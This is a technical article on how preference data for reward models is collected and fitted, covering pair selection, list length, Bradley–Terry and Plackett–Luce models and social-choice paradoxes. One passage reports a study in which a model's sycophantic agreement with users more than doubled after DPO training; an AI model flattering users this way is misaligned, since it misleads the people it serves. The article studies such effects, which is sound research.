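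Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with sixteen items and a two-layer network. They varied whether the losing items came mostly from the bottom or the top of the score range. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, although high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing items to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

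They then trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. All the test pairs came from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, and a separate reward model labelled them.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

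SHP does better than the first two datasets, although it has the narrowest margins and, judging by margins alone, should have done worse. The first two datasets concentrate on safety and have little to do with most of the test pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and does no worse, so on this evidence connectivity is only a rough guide to performance. However, a developer can calculate it before paying for more comparisons.

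### The current model or a wide mix

During tuning, the reward model has to score whatever the language model currently generates. This is the main argument for having raters compare the current model's responses, and for drawing new ones as the model changes. A reward model trained once, on other models' text, may have to score responses unlike any in its data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, the language model keeps generating new responses, and a reward model trained beforehand compares every pair of them.

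Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) identify in *PILAF* a less obvious drawback of drawing both responses from the current model. Bradley–Terry training corrects scores in response to errors in the predicted probabilities, but the quality of the tuned model depends on errors in the score gaps. When a gap is wide, a sizeable error in it hardly changes the probability, so training does little to correct it. The slope of the probability with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the higher-scoring response wins, and it falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.105 at a gap of 2.

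Their remedy is to draw some of the pairs from two altered versions of the current model. One exaggerates the current model's departures from the original model and the other partly undoes them, which produces more pairs with wide gaps. In the theoretical version, a pair with a gap of 2 becomes 2.4 times as common relative to a pair with no gap, exactly enough to offset the difference in slope. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a practical version of the method needed over 40% less annotation and computing in one of two training set-ups. These experiments also used a reward model in place of human raters, so the assumption that each response has a single score held by construction. It may not hold for human raters.

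The case for a wide mix is that one model's responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other, and the reward model learns nothing about features that never vary within a choice set. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training a small Qwen model on pairs from a many-model mix raised its average score on seven benchmarks by 3.2 points. Training on pairs from each of five two-model combinations raised it by 0.2 to 1.3 points. About two-fifths of the mix's total gain came from a single instruction-following test, and the mix produced no gain on one set of mathematics problems.

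The two approaches can be combined, as in the larger Apertus model. A mix of responses trains the reward model to predict raters' preferences broadly, and newer samples from the current model can then correct it on the kinds of responses the model now produces after tuning.

### Close pairs or distant pairs

Raters are more likely to pick the better response when the two differ a lot. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the true scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the better of two random responses about 67% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, and about 78% if it is 2. In their simulations, Sun and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt and paired either the middle two or the best and the worst. The middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. Random pairs had average score gaps nearly as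 small as those of the middle pairs, which is discouraging because developers get random pairs by default.

The Olmo developers ran into this when they modernised an older recipe with a better judge and better models. Their test model averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.5 with the old data. They suspected that the responses were now all good, leaving too little contrast between them. Always including weak models in the pool raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. These results are for DPO and may not carry over to reward models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from the 32B and 0.6B Qwen models worked well only for DPO.

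A reward model learns little from an easy comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade* deliberately made some of its pairs harder by getting a stronger model to write bad responses, for instance by giving it a slightly off-topic prompt, and setting these against good responses from a weaker model. A reward model can't pick the better response in such a pair by recognising the stronger model's style.

If choices follow the logit, a developer should want pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other still sometimes wins. Suppose a score is a weight times a feature, and two responses differ by d in that feature. The information that one comparison gives about the weight is d²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is zero when the responses have the same amount of the feature, and it falls towards zero again as the outcome becomes certain. It peaks at a score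 gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time.

### Random pairs or designed pairs

Choosing pairs at random requires no earlier reward model, but many of the resulting comparisons are uninformative. Melikidze and colleagues tested ways to choose better pairs. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 30 models, and a reward model estimated each response's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked two responses, a judge compared them, and the reward model was trained on the result before the next batch. The two rules they recommend favour pairs whose scores could plausibly be far apart, given the uncertainty. Using these rules and as little as a sixth of the labelled data, they matched or beat earlier methods.

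In that procedure the developer chooses the pair before the judge compares it, so the usual loss needs no correction. Pairing the highest- and lowest-rated responses, as the Apertus developers did for their 24-model pool, is different because the developer uses the ratings to choose the pair. Suppose a judge ranks A, B and C according to the Plackett–Luce model, and A is twice as attractive as B or C. The order A, C, B has probability 1/4 and the order B, C, A has probability 1/12, so A wins by three to one among the stored pairs that contain A and B, although the true odds are two to one. The scores are therefore too far apart, even though IIA holds perfectly.

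The original UltraFeedback recipe avoids this. As Melikidze and colleagues describe it, a judge rates four responses and the developer pairs the highest-rated one with a random one of the other three. This is McFadden's uniform conditioning, which gives the right odds if the judge's choices satisfy IIA. It needs four ratings per pair, while the highest-and-lowest method needs a rating for every response in the pool.

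### Drawing winners and losers independently

Some designs guarantee that one score per response will fit the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever, for a given prompt, the winning response and the losing response come from two separate, independent draws. Let p₊(y) be the probability of drawing y as a winner and p₋(y) the probability of drawing it as a loser. The odds that y beats z in the data are then

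p₊(y) p₋(z) / [p₊(z) p₋(y)] = [p₊(y)/p₋(y)] ÷ [p₊(z)/p₋(z)].

This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the score of y is ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When a rater chooses between two ordinary samples, the winner is not independent of the loser, since a weak response can win only against a weaker one. The Bradley–Terry model can still be correct if raters follow it. Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for any preferences that fit the model, one could construct a dataset with independent winners and losers that has the same preferences. They warn that the model may fit badly when someone produces the winner by editing the loser, which makes the two strongly dependent.

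Pairs from a large and a small Qwen model meet the condition almost by design. But their score is the log of how many times likelier the large model is than the small one to write a text, so it reflects every difference in how the two write, including the large model's longer responses. The Olmo developers therefore discarded chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). Such a filter makes winners and losers dependent, but if it treats both orders of a pair alike, it cancels out of the odds and the Bradley–Terry model still fits.

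Other habits are harder to filter out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and that training on two-model pairs alone led to more of it than training on judged pairs alone. A single score can fit such data perfectly and still reward a habit that no rater asked for.

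## Choosing how many responses to show at once

Once a language model has written several responses to a prompt, the developer can show a rater two of them or a longer list. A longer list takes more time to read. How much the developer learns from it depends on whether the rater picks a favourite or ranks all the responses, and on whether IIA holds. With some populations of raters, a reward model trained on favourites from lists of four will give higher scores to the responses that most raters like less.

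### What a longer list is worth if IIA holds

If raters follow the logit and the responses to a prompt have nearly equal scores, the information a choice gives about a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's variance within the list. In a list of K responses, that variance averages (K − 1)/K of the feature's variance across all responses to the prompt, which is 1/2 for a pair and 3/4 for a list of four. A rater who picks the best of four therefore provides 1.5 times as much information as one who compares a pair, but has to read twice as many responses. The developer would learn more by splitting the same four responses into two pairs.

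A full ranking gives much more information than a favourite alone. Under the Plackett–Luce model, ranking four responses amounts to choosing from four, then from three, then from two. Together these choices give 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, which is 3.8 times the 1/2 from a single pair. For a list of nine, the longest that InstructGPT's raters saw, a favourite gives 1.8 times as much information as a pair, and a full ranking gives 12.3 times as much.

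The developer can fit the Plackett–Luce model to a ranking directly, or split the ranking into all its pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to those, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge to the true scores if raters follow Plackett–Luce and the score is a weighted sum of known features. The direct fit has lower variance on the same rankings.

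Earlier mathematical guarantees got worse as lists got longer. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove one that improves as lists get longer. With T rankings of K responses each and d features, their method chooses responses that fall short of the best ones by at most an amount of order d/√(TK). Since TK is the total number of responses shown, this guarantee is the same for 100 rankings of eight responses as for 400 pairs. Longer lists might do better than the guarantee, because the theoretical limit they derive is lower, of order d/(K√T).

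In their simulations, the shortfall did shrink as lists grew from two responses to ten, as it did on two collections of real text as lists grew to seven. Splitting the rankings into pairs worked better than fitting them directly, which they attributed to approximations their method needs with the Plackett–Luce loss. However, they counted rankings rather than reading time, and a single score function produced all the rankings, so the simulated raters all had the same tastes.

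### How a majority can lose

Xu and colleagues constructed a population of raters who prefer different kinds of response. We can think of the two kinds as detailed and brief answers to a question, where 60% of raters like detailed answers and 40% like brief ones. Raters are indifferent between answers of the same kind, so each rater picks at random among the answers of the kind they like. The language model writes detailed answers 80% of the time.

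Suppose the developer shows four answers, records only the favourite, and fits a logit with one score for detailed answers and one for brief answers. Take a list with three detailed answers and one brief one. A detailed answer wins 60% of the time, because 60% of raters prefer detailed answers, however many are on the list. If the two scores were equal, the logit would give each answer a 25% chance of winning, so a detailed answer would win 75% of the time. To fit the data, training has to push the score of detailed answers below that of brief ones.

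The same reasoning covers lists of any length. Lists that contain only one kind say nothing about the gap between the two scores. Among mixed lists, the brief answers end up with the higher score if the average share of detailed answers on the list is greater than the share of raters who like them. If the language model writes detailed answers with probability ζ, that average share is

F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K).

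The numerator is ζ, the average share over all lists, minus the contribution of lists that are entirely detailed. The denominator is the probability that a list is mixed. With ζ = 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Responses shown | F | Outcome for a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Wins |
| 3 | 0.60 | Exact tie |
| 4 | 0.66 | Loses |
| 8 | 0.76 | Loses |

As lists get longer, F approaches 0.8, so detailed answers eventually need the support of more than 80% of raters. With lists of four, the fitted logit gives a brief answer a 57% chance of beating a detailed one, but the true chance is 40%.

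The error works against whichever kind of answer the language model writes more often. If it wrote both kinds equally often, F would be 0.5 for every list length and the majority would win. When a developer keeps drawing new lists from the current model, successful tuning therefore makes the problem worse. With lists of four, the logit favours detailed answers only while they make up less than about 68% of the samples. Once tuning raises their share above that level, the next round of data will lower it again.

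In simulations of this population, Xu and colleagues found that a language model tuned on pairs almost always wrote detailed answers, while one tuned on longer lists almost always wrote brief ones. They prove that the same happens with DPO, which fits the same choice probabilities. The collapse is nearly complete partly because, in their set-up, the penalty for drifting from the original model counts for less and less as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, tuning multiplies the original odds of a detailed answer over a brief one by exp(score gap / penalty coefficient), where the score gap is the detailed answer's score minus the brief one's. With lists of four, the share of detailed answers would fall only from 80% to 75% at a coefficient of 1, but to 17% at a coefficient of 0.1.

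### One list, four ways to train on it

Besides choosing how many responses to show, the developer decides what to record and how to fit a reward model to it. Suppose the same population of raters sees a list of two detailed answers, A and B, and one brief answer, C. A and B are each ranked first 30% of the time, and C is ranked first 40% of the time. Raters who like detailed answers would put C last and rank A and B in either order, while the others would put C first.

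The table gives the chance, under each fitted model, that a detailed answer beats a brief one. The last column does the same for three detailed answers and one brief one.

| What the developer fits | Two detailed, one brief | Three detailed, one brief |
|---|---|---|
| Logit on the favourite | 43% | 33% |
| Pairs of the favourite against each loser | 43% | 33% |
| Plackett–Luce on the full ranking | 67% | 71% |
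| Every pair in the full ranking | 60% | 60% |
| True share in a direct comparison | 60% | 60% |

The logit model fitted to favourites has to reproduce the winning shares of 30% for A, 30% for B and 40% for C, so it gives C a 57% chance of beating A. People who prefer detailed answers split their votes between A and B, and the data don't show that those who picked A would also have chosen B over C.

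Recording each favourite as the winner of a pair with every other response in its list doesn't help. A beats C in the 30% of cases where A wins the list, and C beats A in the 40% where C wins, so the odds are again four to three in favour of C. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) shows that if Plackett–Luce holds, then among v lists won by either of two options, the chance that the recorded win rate exceeds the true rate by η or more is at most exp(−2vη²). For 1,000 such lists and an error of five percentage points, that is under 1%. But Plackett–Luce doesn't hold in the example, so a larger dataset only makes the developer more confident in the incorrect figure of 57%.

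The Plackett–Luce model errs in the opposite direction. Let x be the exponential of C's score minus A's. Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood of the rankings is

0.4 ln x − ln(2 + x) − 0.6 ln(1 + x),

which is highest at x = 1/2, where A beats C two times out of three. The first two terms come from the choice of a favourite, which on its own would make C look too good. The last term comes from the choice of second place after a detailed answer has won. Plackett–Luce treats this as a new choice by a random member of the population, who might well pick C. In fact only fans of detailed answers are still choosing between a detailed answer and C at this stage, and none of them picks C. The model explains this unanimity by widening the score gap.

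Using every pair in the full ranking gives the right answer because each rater ranks A and C in the same order whether or not B is on the list. Sixty per cent of rankings have A above C, which is the share of raters who would choose A if those two were the only responses. This holds for any population in which each rater has their own fixed order of preference, but not if a third response changes a rater's mind about the other two.

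Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which ways of splitting a ranking into pairs will recover the true scores as data accumulate. If the random parts of utility follow the Gumbel distribution, as the logit assumes, a developer can pair the top response with each response below it and ignore the other pairs. If they follow a symmetric distribution such as the normal, the developer needs every pair, equally weighted. So a developer who trains only on pairs that include the top response is relying on the logit, even if the list has no near-duplicates.

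### Partial rankings

Ranking all nine responses is a lot of work, so a developer may ask raters for only their top two, which brings back part of the problem. Suppose there are three detailed answers and one brief one, and 60% of raters prefer detailed answers. Each of these raters puts two detailed answers on top and leaves the third unranked alongside the brief one. Any particular detailed answer therefore beats the brief one in only two-thirds of their lists, or 40% of all lists. The brief answer beats it in the other raters' 40%, so the two appear tied even though 60% of raters prefer the detailed answer.

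Partial rankings can mislead even when IIA holds. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns that extracting every available pair from partial rankings and weighting the pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose raters follow Plackett–Luce, A is twice as attractive as B or C, and the developer asks only for the worst of the three. A comes last 1/6 of the time and B 5/12 of the time. In the resulting pairs, A beats B by 2.5 to one, although the true odds are two to one.

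If raters will name only a favourite, the developer should show them two responses. If the developer wants to show more, raters should rank the whole list and the reward model should train on every pair. Training on pairs gives up the lower variance that Zhu and colleagues proved for fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly, but their result holds only if that model is right. Pairs from the same ranking overlap, so the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine carry about as much information as 12 independent comparisons. Treating them as 36 independent comparisons would overstate how precisely the data determine the scores.

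Some datasets leave no choice, because they record only the favourite from each list. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer service agent, who picks one or writes another. They propose turning such choices into pairs as a possible remedy, but caution that this may have its own flaws. In the example, doing so with a single favourite per list does not change the error.

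### A test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested whether an actual reward model would make this mistake, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered in one short sentence, while GPT-4 usually added something about the Manhattan Project. They built two training sets of 800 queries from these answers. Each query contained one answer from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second.

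GPT-4 also simulated the raters. In 30% of cases it was told to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and in the rest as someone who wanted to learn more. These simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw two answers or four. A reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a very small Google language model, was then trained on their choices.

On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs matched the simulated raters' choices about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible score when 30% of raters prefer the other answer. The reward model trained on lists of four matched their choices less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. The two-type model predicts this result. Raters choose the GPT-3.5 answer in 30% of the lists and each GPT-4 answer in about 23%, so a logit model fitted to those choices should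 give GPT-3.5 a 56% chance of being preferred in a direct comparison.

The experiment shows that a neural network can make the mistake, but gives little evidence of how often one would. The researchers report results for a single prompt, though they say that others gave similar results. One language model simulated all the raters, with two sharply different instructions, whereas many people would like an answer that is both short and informative. The mix of answers also matters. With a fixed list of one and three, the threshold is 75%, not far above the 70% who favoured GPT-4. If the simulated raters had favoured GPT-4 80% of the time, the same lists should have produced the right order.

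The paper's explanation of the result also contains an arithmetical slip, which does not affect the experiment. In its example, a rater picks a concise answer over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the paper says that under IIA this would rise to 2/3 if there were three informative answers. The probability would instead fall to 2/(2 + 9), or 2/11, because IIA keeps the odds between the concise answer and each informative one at two to three. The figure of 2/3 comes from the reverse calculation. If a rater still picks the concise answer 2/5 of the time from the list of four, a logit fitted to that list will predict that it beats a single informative answer 2/3 of the time.

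### How far ordinary training escapes

Most developers, however, train on pairs. A mixed pair has one answer of each kind, so votes can't split between similar answers, and F is 0.5 whatever the language model tends to write. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons and then tuning against it. InstructGPT also avoids the flaw, since training on every pair in a full ranking is the only treatment in the table that gets the odds right. Xu and colleagues are mainly warning people who want to change the query format, although they also describe training methods that go wrong on pairs when one kind of answer has many more paraphrases than the other.

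*STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching language models to follow complicated instructions, uses a DPO-style loss that compares one preferred response with a whole group of unranked alternatives rather than a single one. This is a logit model of which response is the favourite. It is harmless if the preferred response is better by a standard everyone shares, such as whether it followed the instructions. It would be risky if raters had different tastes and the alternatives resembled each other.

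Showing raters only two responses at a time doesn't prevent every effect of adding an option. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF favoured option B, the majority's choice, when the data covered only B and R, but gave almost all the probability to R when the data also covered a third option, G. The problem comes from summarising a whole dataset of conflicting preferences with one score per option, so it can arise even if raters only see two options at a time.

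### Later experiments with longer lists

More recent experiments have mostly found that longer lists help. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) had a reward model judge several responses to each prompt, then tuned Llama-3-8B on the results using different methods. The table shows the percentage of the tuned models' answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval also has a version that adjusts for answer length.

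| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Logit on the best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Logit on the top two of five, in order | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| DPO on every pair implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |

Training on the best of five raised the AlpacaEval score by eight points, but the length-adjusted score hardly changed, which suggests that most of the gain came from longer answers. The gain on Arena-Hard was smaller.

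The poor result for every implied pair is only weak evidence against splitting lists into pairs. A single reward model made all the judgements, so there was no minority for a split vote to favour, and the two-type problem couldn't arise. The pairs also came from partial rankings. The benchmarks measure the quality of the tuned model's answers, which can improve even if the fitted odds between responses are wrong.

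Tang and Feng also varied the length of the list, using a choice model based on rank order instead of the logit. The unadjusted AlpacaEval score was 48.7 with pairs, 50.5 with the best of three and 51.2 with the best of five. Ranking the top two of five gave 53.0, but ranking the top four gave 51.1. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, the differences between neighbouring settings could easily be due to chance. Tang and Feng suggest that ordering the weaker responses is harder and so adds noise, and they recommend lists and rankings of moderate length. Training time rose from 2.3 hours with pairs to 3.5 hours with lists of five.

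A comparison closer to the four treatments comes from robotics. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna rank lists of three, four and five images of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. They trained reward models on the rankings both with Plackett–Luce and by splitting them into every pair. In two of the three tasks, one of these methods had the highest average success rate among those that learned from preferences, ahead of training on ordinary pairs. In every task, Plackett–Luce was competitive with the best alternative for at least one list length. That is a lenient test, because Plackett–Luce was tried with three list lengths and ordinary pairs with only one. The rater is also told the goal of each task in advance, such as opening a drawer, which leaves much less room for the divided tastes that make Plackett–Luce overshoot.

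## What the fitted scores mean when no single score fits

When raters see only two responses at a time, similar responses can't split the vote, but there may still be no scores that reproduce their choices. Suppose ten raters each have a fixed ranking of three responses, A, B and C. Five rank them ABC, three CBA, one BCA and one CAB. Six of the ten then prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and five prefer A to C.

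Each rater is consistent, but the group breaks the product rule. The odds of A over B are 1.5 to one, and so are the odds of B over C. Under the product rule, A would beat C by 2.25 to one, or 69% of the time, but they tie. A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to these raters' choices, but the scores will depend on which pairs the raters compared.

| Pairs in the data | Order of the scores | A over B | B over C | A over C |
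|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| B–C and A–C | B first, A and C level | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| A–B and A–C | A and C level, B last | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| All three, equally often | A, B, C | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| True preferences | | 60% | 60% | 50% |

When fitted only to comparisons of B–C and A–C, the model scores B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. In each of the first three rows, the model fits the data perfectly but is wrong about the one pair missing from that data. Collecting more comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal the mistake.

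### The closest scores

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general result about what Bradley–Terry training finds in such cases. For each pair, let p be the true share of raters who prefer the first response and q the share that the model predicts. With unlimited data,

average loss = constant + average over compared pairs of [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The constant is the loss that would remain even if every prediction were right, because raters disagree with one another. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, which is zero when p and q are equal. The loss weights each pair by how often raters compare it, regardless of which response they prefer, and these frequencies make up the comparison distribution. Training therefore finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true preferences, with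 the most weight on the most common pairs. A pair that never appears has no weight, so in the table's first row the model can be wrong about A and C by 19 percentage points without increasing the loss.

The log odds are 0.405 for A over B, 0.405 for B over C and zero for C over A, which add up to 0.81. Score differences around a loop always add up to zero, so the fitted model must be off by 0.81 in total. When all three pairs are equally common, it is off by about 0.27 on each.

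The training loss gives little sign of this. In the last fit, the average loss is 0.689 per comparison, while predicting the true preference probabilities would give 0.680 and predicting even odds for every pair would give 0.693. A developer cannot tell from the 0.689 alone whether the remaining loss comes from disagreement among raters or because no set of scores fits their preferences.

In a simulation with sixteen items, Pukdee and colleagues created two sets of preferences, one that scores could fit exactly and one that they could not. Both sets had the same closest scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that scores could fit, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the others.

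"Closest" here means closest among the scores that the network can represent, so errors can occur even when raters all agree. Suppose a network scores answers by length alone. Every rater prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one, and prefers both to a 120-word one that contains a mistake. The longer answer wins in two of the three pairs, and the lengths differ most in those two, so training gives length a positive weight. The network then scores the 120-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every rater prefers the shorter answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that such failures can occur with a wide range of loss functions when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and they report that later work extended it to richer families of networks. If each response's score could be set independently,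 Bradley–Terry training would respect unanimous preferences.

### The best scores depend on the sampling policy

Developers often sample both responses in a pair from the same language model, so how often a pair appears depends on how likely the model is to write each response. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that if no single score fits the raters' preferences, the best-fitting scores change with the sampling policy, even among policies that could produce the same responses.

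The proof begins with a property of the best scores. Let π(z) be the probability that the policy writes response z, and let p(y, z) and q(y, z) be the true and predicted chances that y beats z. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in the score of y brings no improvement, which requires that

Σ π(z) q(y, z) = Σ π(z) p(y, z), with both sums running over every response z.

The left-hand side is the model's prediction of y's average win rate against responses from the policy, and the right-hand side is the actual average. So the model predicts every response's average win rate exactly, even when it is wrong about particular pairs.

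If the policy starts to write C more often while A and B keep their relative frequencies, more of A's comparisons will be with C. The scores fitted when all three pairs were equally common predict that A beats C 57% of the time instead of 50%. They would therefore overstate A's average win rate under the new policy, so they can't be the best scores for it.

In the example, A scores higher than B until C makes up more than half of the policy's responses. B then scores higher, because it beats C 60% of the time and A only ties with C. If 80% of the responses are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the model predicts that B beats A 56% of the time. This reversal doesn't require any change in the raters' preferences. The policy may be more likely to generate C, or C may have many near-copies.

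Tuning also changes the policy. A developer who started with mostly C responses would at first tune the language model towards B. Once C fell below half the responses, a reward model fitted to new comparisons would put A first. Munos and colleagues argue that developers who alternate between tuning and collecting data therefore have to relearn the reward model each time. They contrast the reward model with a model that predicts the choice directly from both responses and, in the ideal case, does not depend on the policy.

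Raters who are each consistent can also produce a cycle as a group. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three raters rank three responses so that two-thirds prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. If the policy generates all three equally often, they get equal scores. If it mostly generates one of them, the response that beats that one gets the highest score. Repeated rounds of aggressive tuning could then keep moving the policy around the cycle, with each new reward model scoring a different response highest.

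### Average win rates and the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rates when each response has its own free score and both members of a pair are sampled independently from the same policy. The predicted average win rate of a response equals its true average win rate and rises with its score, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

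This is the ranking produced by the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century for elections. As in the earlier five-voter example, a response gets two points for each first place and one for each second. The ten raters would give A 11 points, B 10 and C 9, and dividing by the maximum of 20 gives average win rates of 55%, 50% and 45%. If the policy writes some responses more often than others, a win over a common response counts more than a win over a rare one.

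Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of average win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament chess players. In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the link with the Borda count for RLHF.

The link between scores and win rates can fail when responses face different opponents. With data on B–C and A–C only, A wins 50% of its comparisons and C wins 45%, yet they get the same score because the model accounts for C also facing the stronger B. So when a developer chooses the pairs deliberately, the scores still depend on the comparison distribution but need not follow the raw win rates.

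### Satisfying Luce's condition and breaking Arrow's

Like any logit, a fitted Bradley–Terry model satisfies IIA in its own predictions. But fitting it combines many people's preferences into one set of scores, and this can violate Arrow's condition, which requires the group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

Suppose all three pairs are compared equally often, and four of the ten raters change their minds about C. The three who ranked the responses C, B, A move C to the middle, and the one who ranked them C, A, B moves C to the bottom. The same six raters still prefer A to B, and the same four still prefer B to A. But B now beats C every time, which raises B's average win rate to 70%, while A's rises only to 60%. A model fitted to the old rankings predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, but one fitted to the new rankings predicts that B beats A 58% of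 the time. Both models satisfy Luce's condition, but the fitting procedure violates Arrow's, because the order of A and B changed when raters changed only their views of C.

The shared name has caused some confusion. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* claims that RLHF violates IIA, while Xu and colleagues claim that RLHF relies on it. The two papers define IIA differently, and an appendix to *Jackpot!* addresses the apparent conflict.

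Fitting the scores by another method would not solve the problem. Scores rank the responses, so Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to any procedure that turns raters' rankings into scores.

### The experiment with a third colour

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows a related effect by training language models. The researchers asked copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. In their simulated population, 60% of people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other 40% ranked them red, green, blue. This is the same pattern as the ten raters' revised rankings, with blue for A, red for B and green for C.

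Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, they picked two colours and a person at random and recorded which colour that person preferred. They then trained a reward model and tuned a language model against it. The tuned model almost always answered blue when the data covered only red and blue, but adding green reversed this, as described earlier, and it almost always answered red.

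The average win rates explain the reversal.

| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

Blue beats each of the other colours in a direct vote, but red gains more than blue when green is included, because everyone prefers red to green. The experiment adds to the list of options, whereas Arrow's condition concerns what happens when voters change their rankings of a fixed list. The revised rankings of A, B and C violate the condition in this strict sense.

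For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with a method designed to approximate a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that people on average prefer its pick to that of any other lottery at least as often as the reverse. When one option beats every other in a direct vote, the maximal lottery always picks that option. The copy trained this way answered blue almost every time, with or without green in the data. In another test, with cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, although nothing in the population's preferences favoured it.

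The RLHF results are so extreme partly because the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the original model. Scores fitted to these preferences put red only about 0.3 above blue. At a penalty coefficient of 1, tuning would multiply the odds of red over blue by about 1.4. That change is much smaller, but it still goes against the 60% who prefer blue.

A developer with several raters per pair could keep blue in front by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do this, and that the scores then follow a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two, red one and green none. But a majority of 51% is then recorded the same way as a majority of 99%.

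### When the frequencies do no harm

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if one score per response does fit the raters' preferences and the network can represent those scores, then as data accumulate, training recovers the true probability for every pair that raters compare, however rarely. If 69% of raters had preferred A to C in the original example, every row of the table would have given the same three percentages. How often each pair was compared would affect only how quickly the estimates became precise, provided that the compared pairs linked all the responses.

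Even when responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a higher average score does not always mean a better chance of being preferred. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses scored 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A language model that writes the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one otherwise has an average score of 0.73. One that always writes the middle response averages 0.69, yet raters would prefer its response to the first model's slightly more than half the time. This conflict can arise only when something, such as the drift penalty, keeps the developer from choosing the best response every time.

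When no single score fits, any score is a summary, and the developer may want one weighted towards likely responses. The reward model is used to guide a language model among the things it might plausibly write, so how an answer compares with other plausible answers matters more than how it compares with text the language model would almost never produce. In the colour example, if the policy wrote red and blue equally often, red would score higher than blue only if green made up more than a fifth of the responses, so a rare third option would not have changed their order.

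This defence works best when the comparisons come from the current policy. If they come from other language models, or if the developer chose pairs that would be informative, the weights reflect those choices instead. The policy may also produce a response often for reasons unrelated to how valuable the response is.

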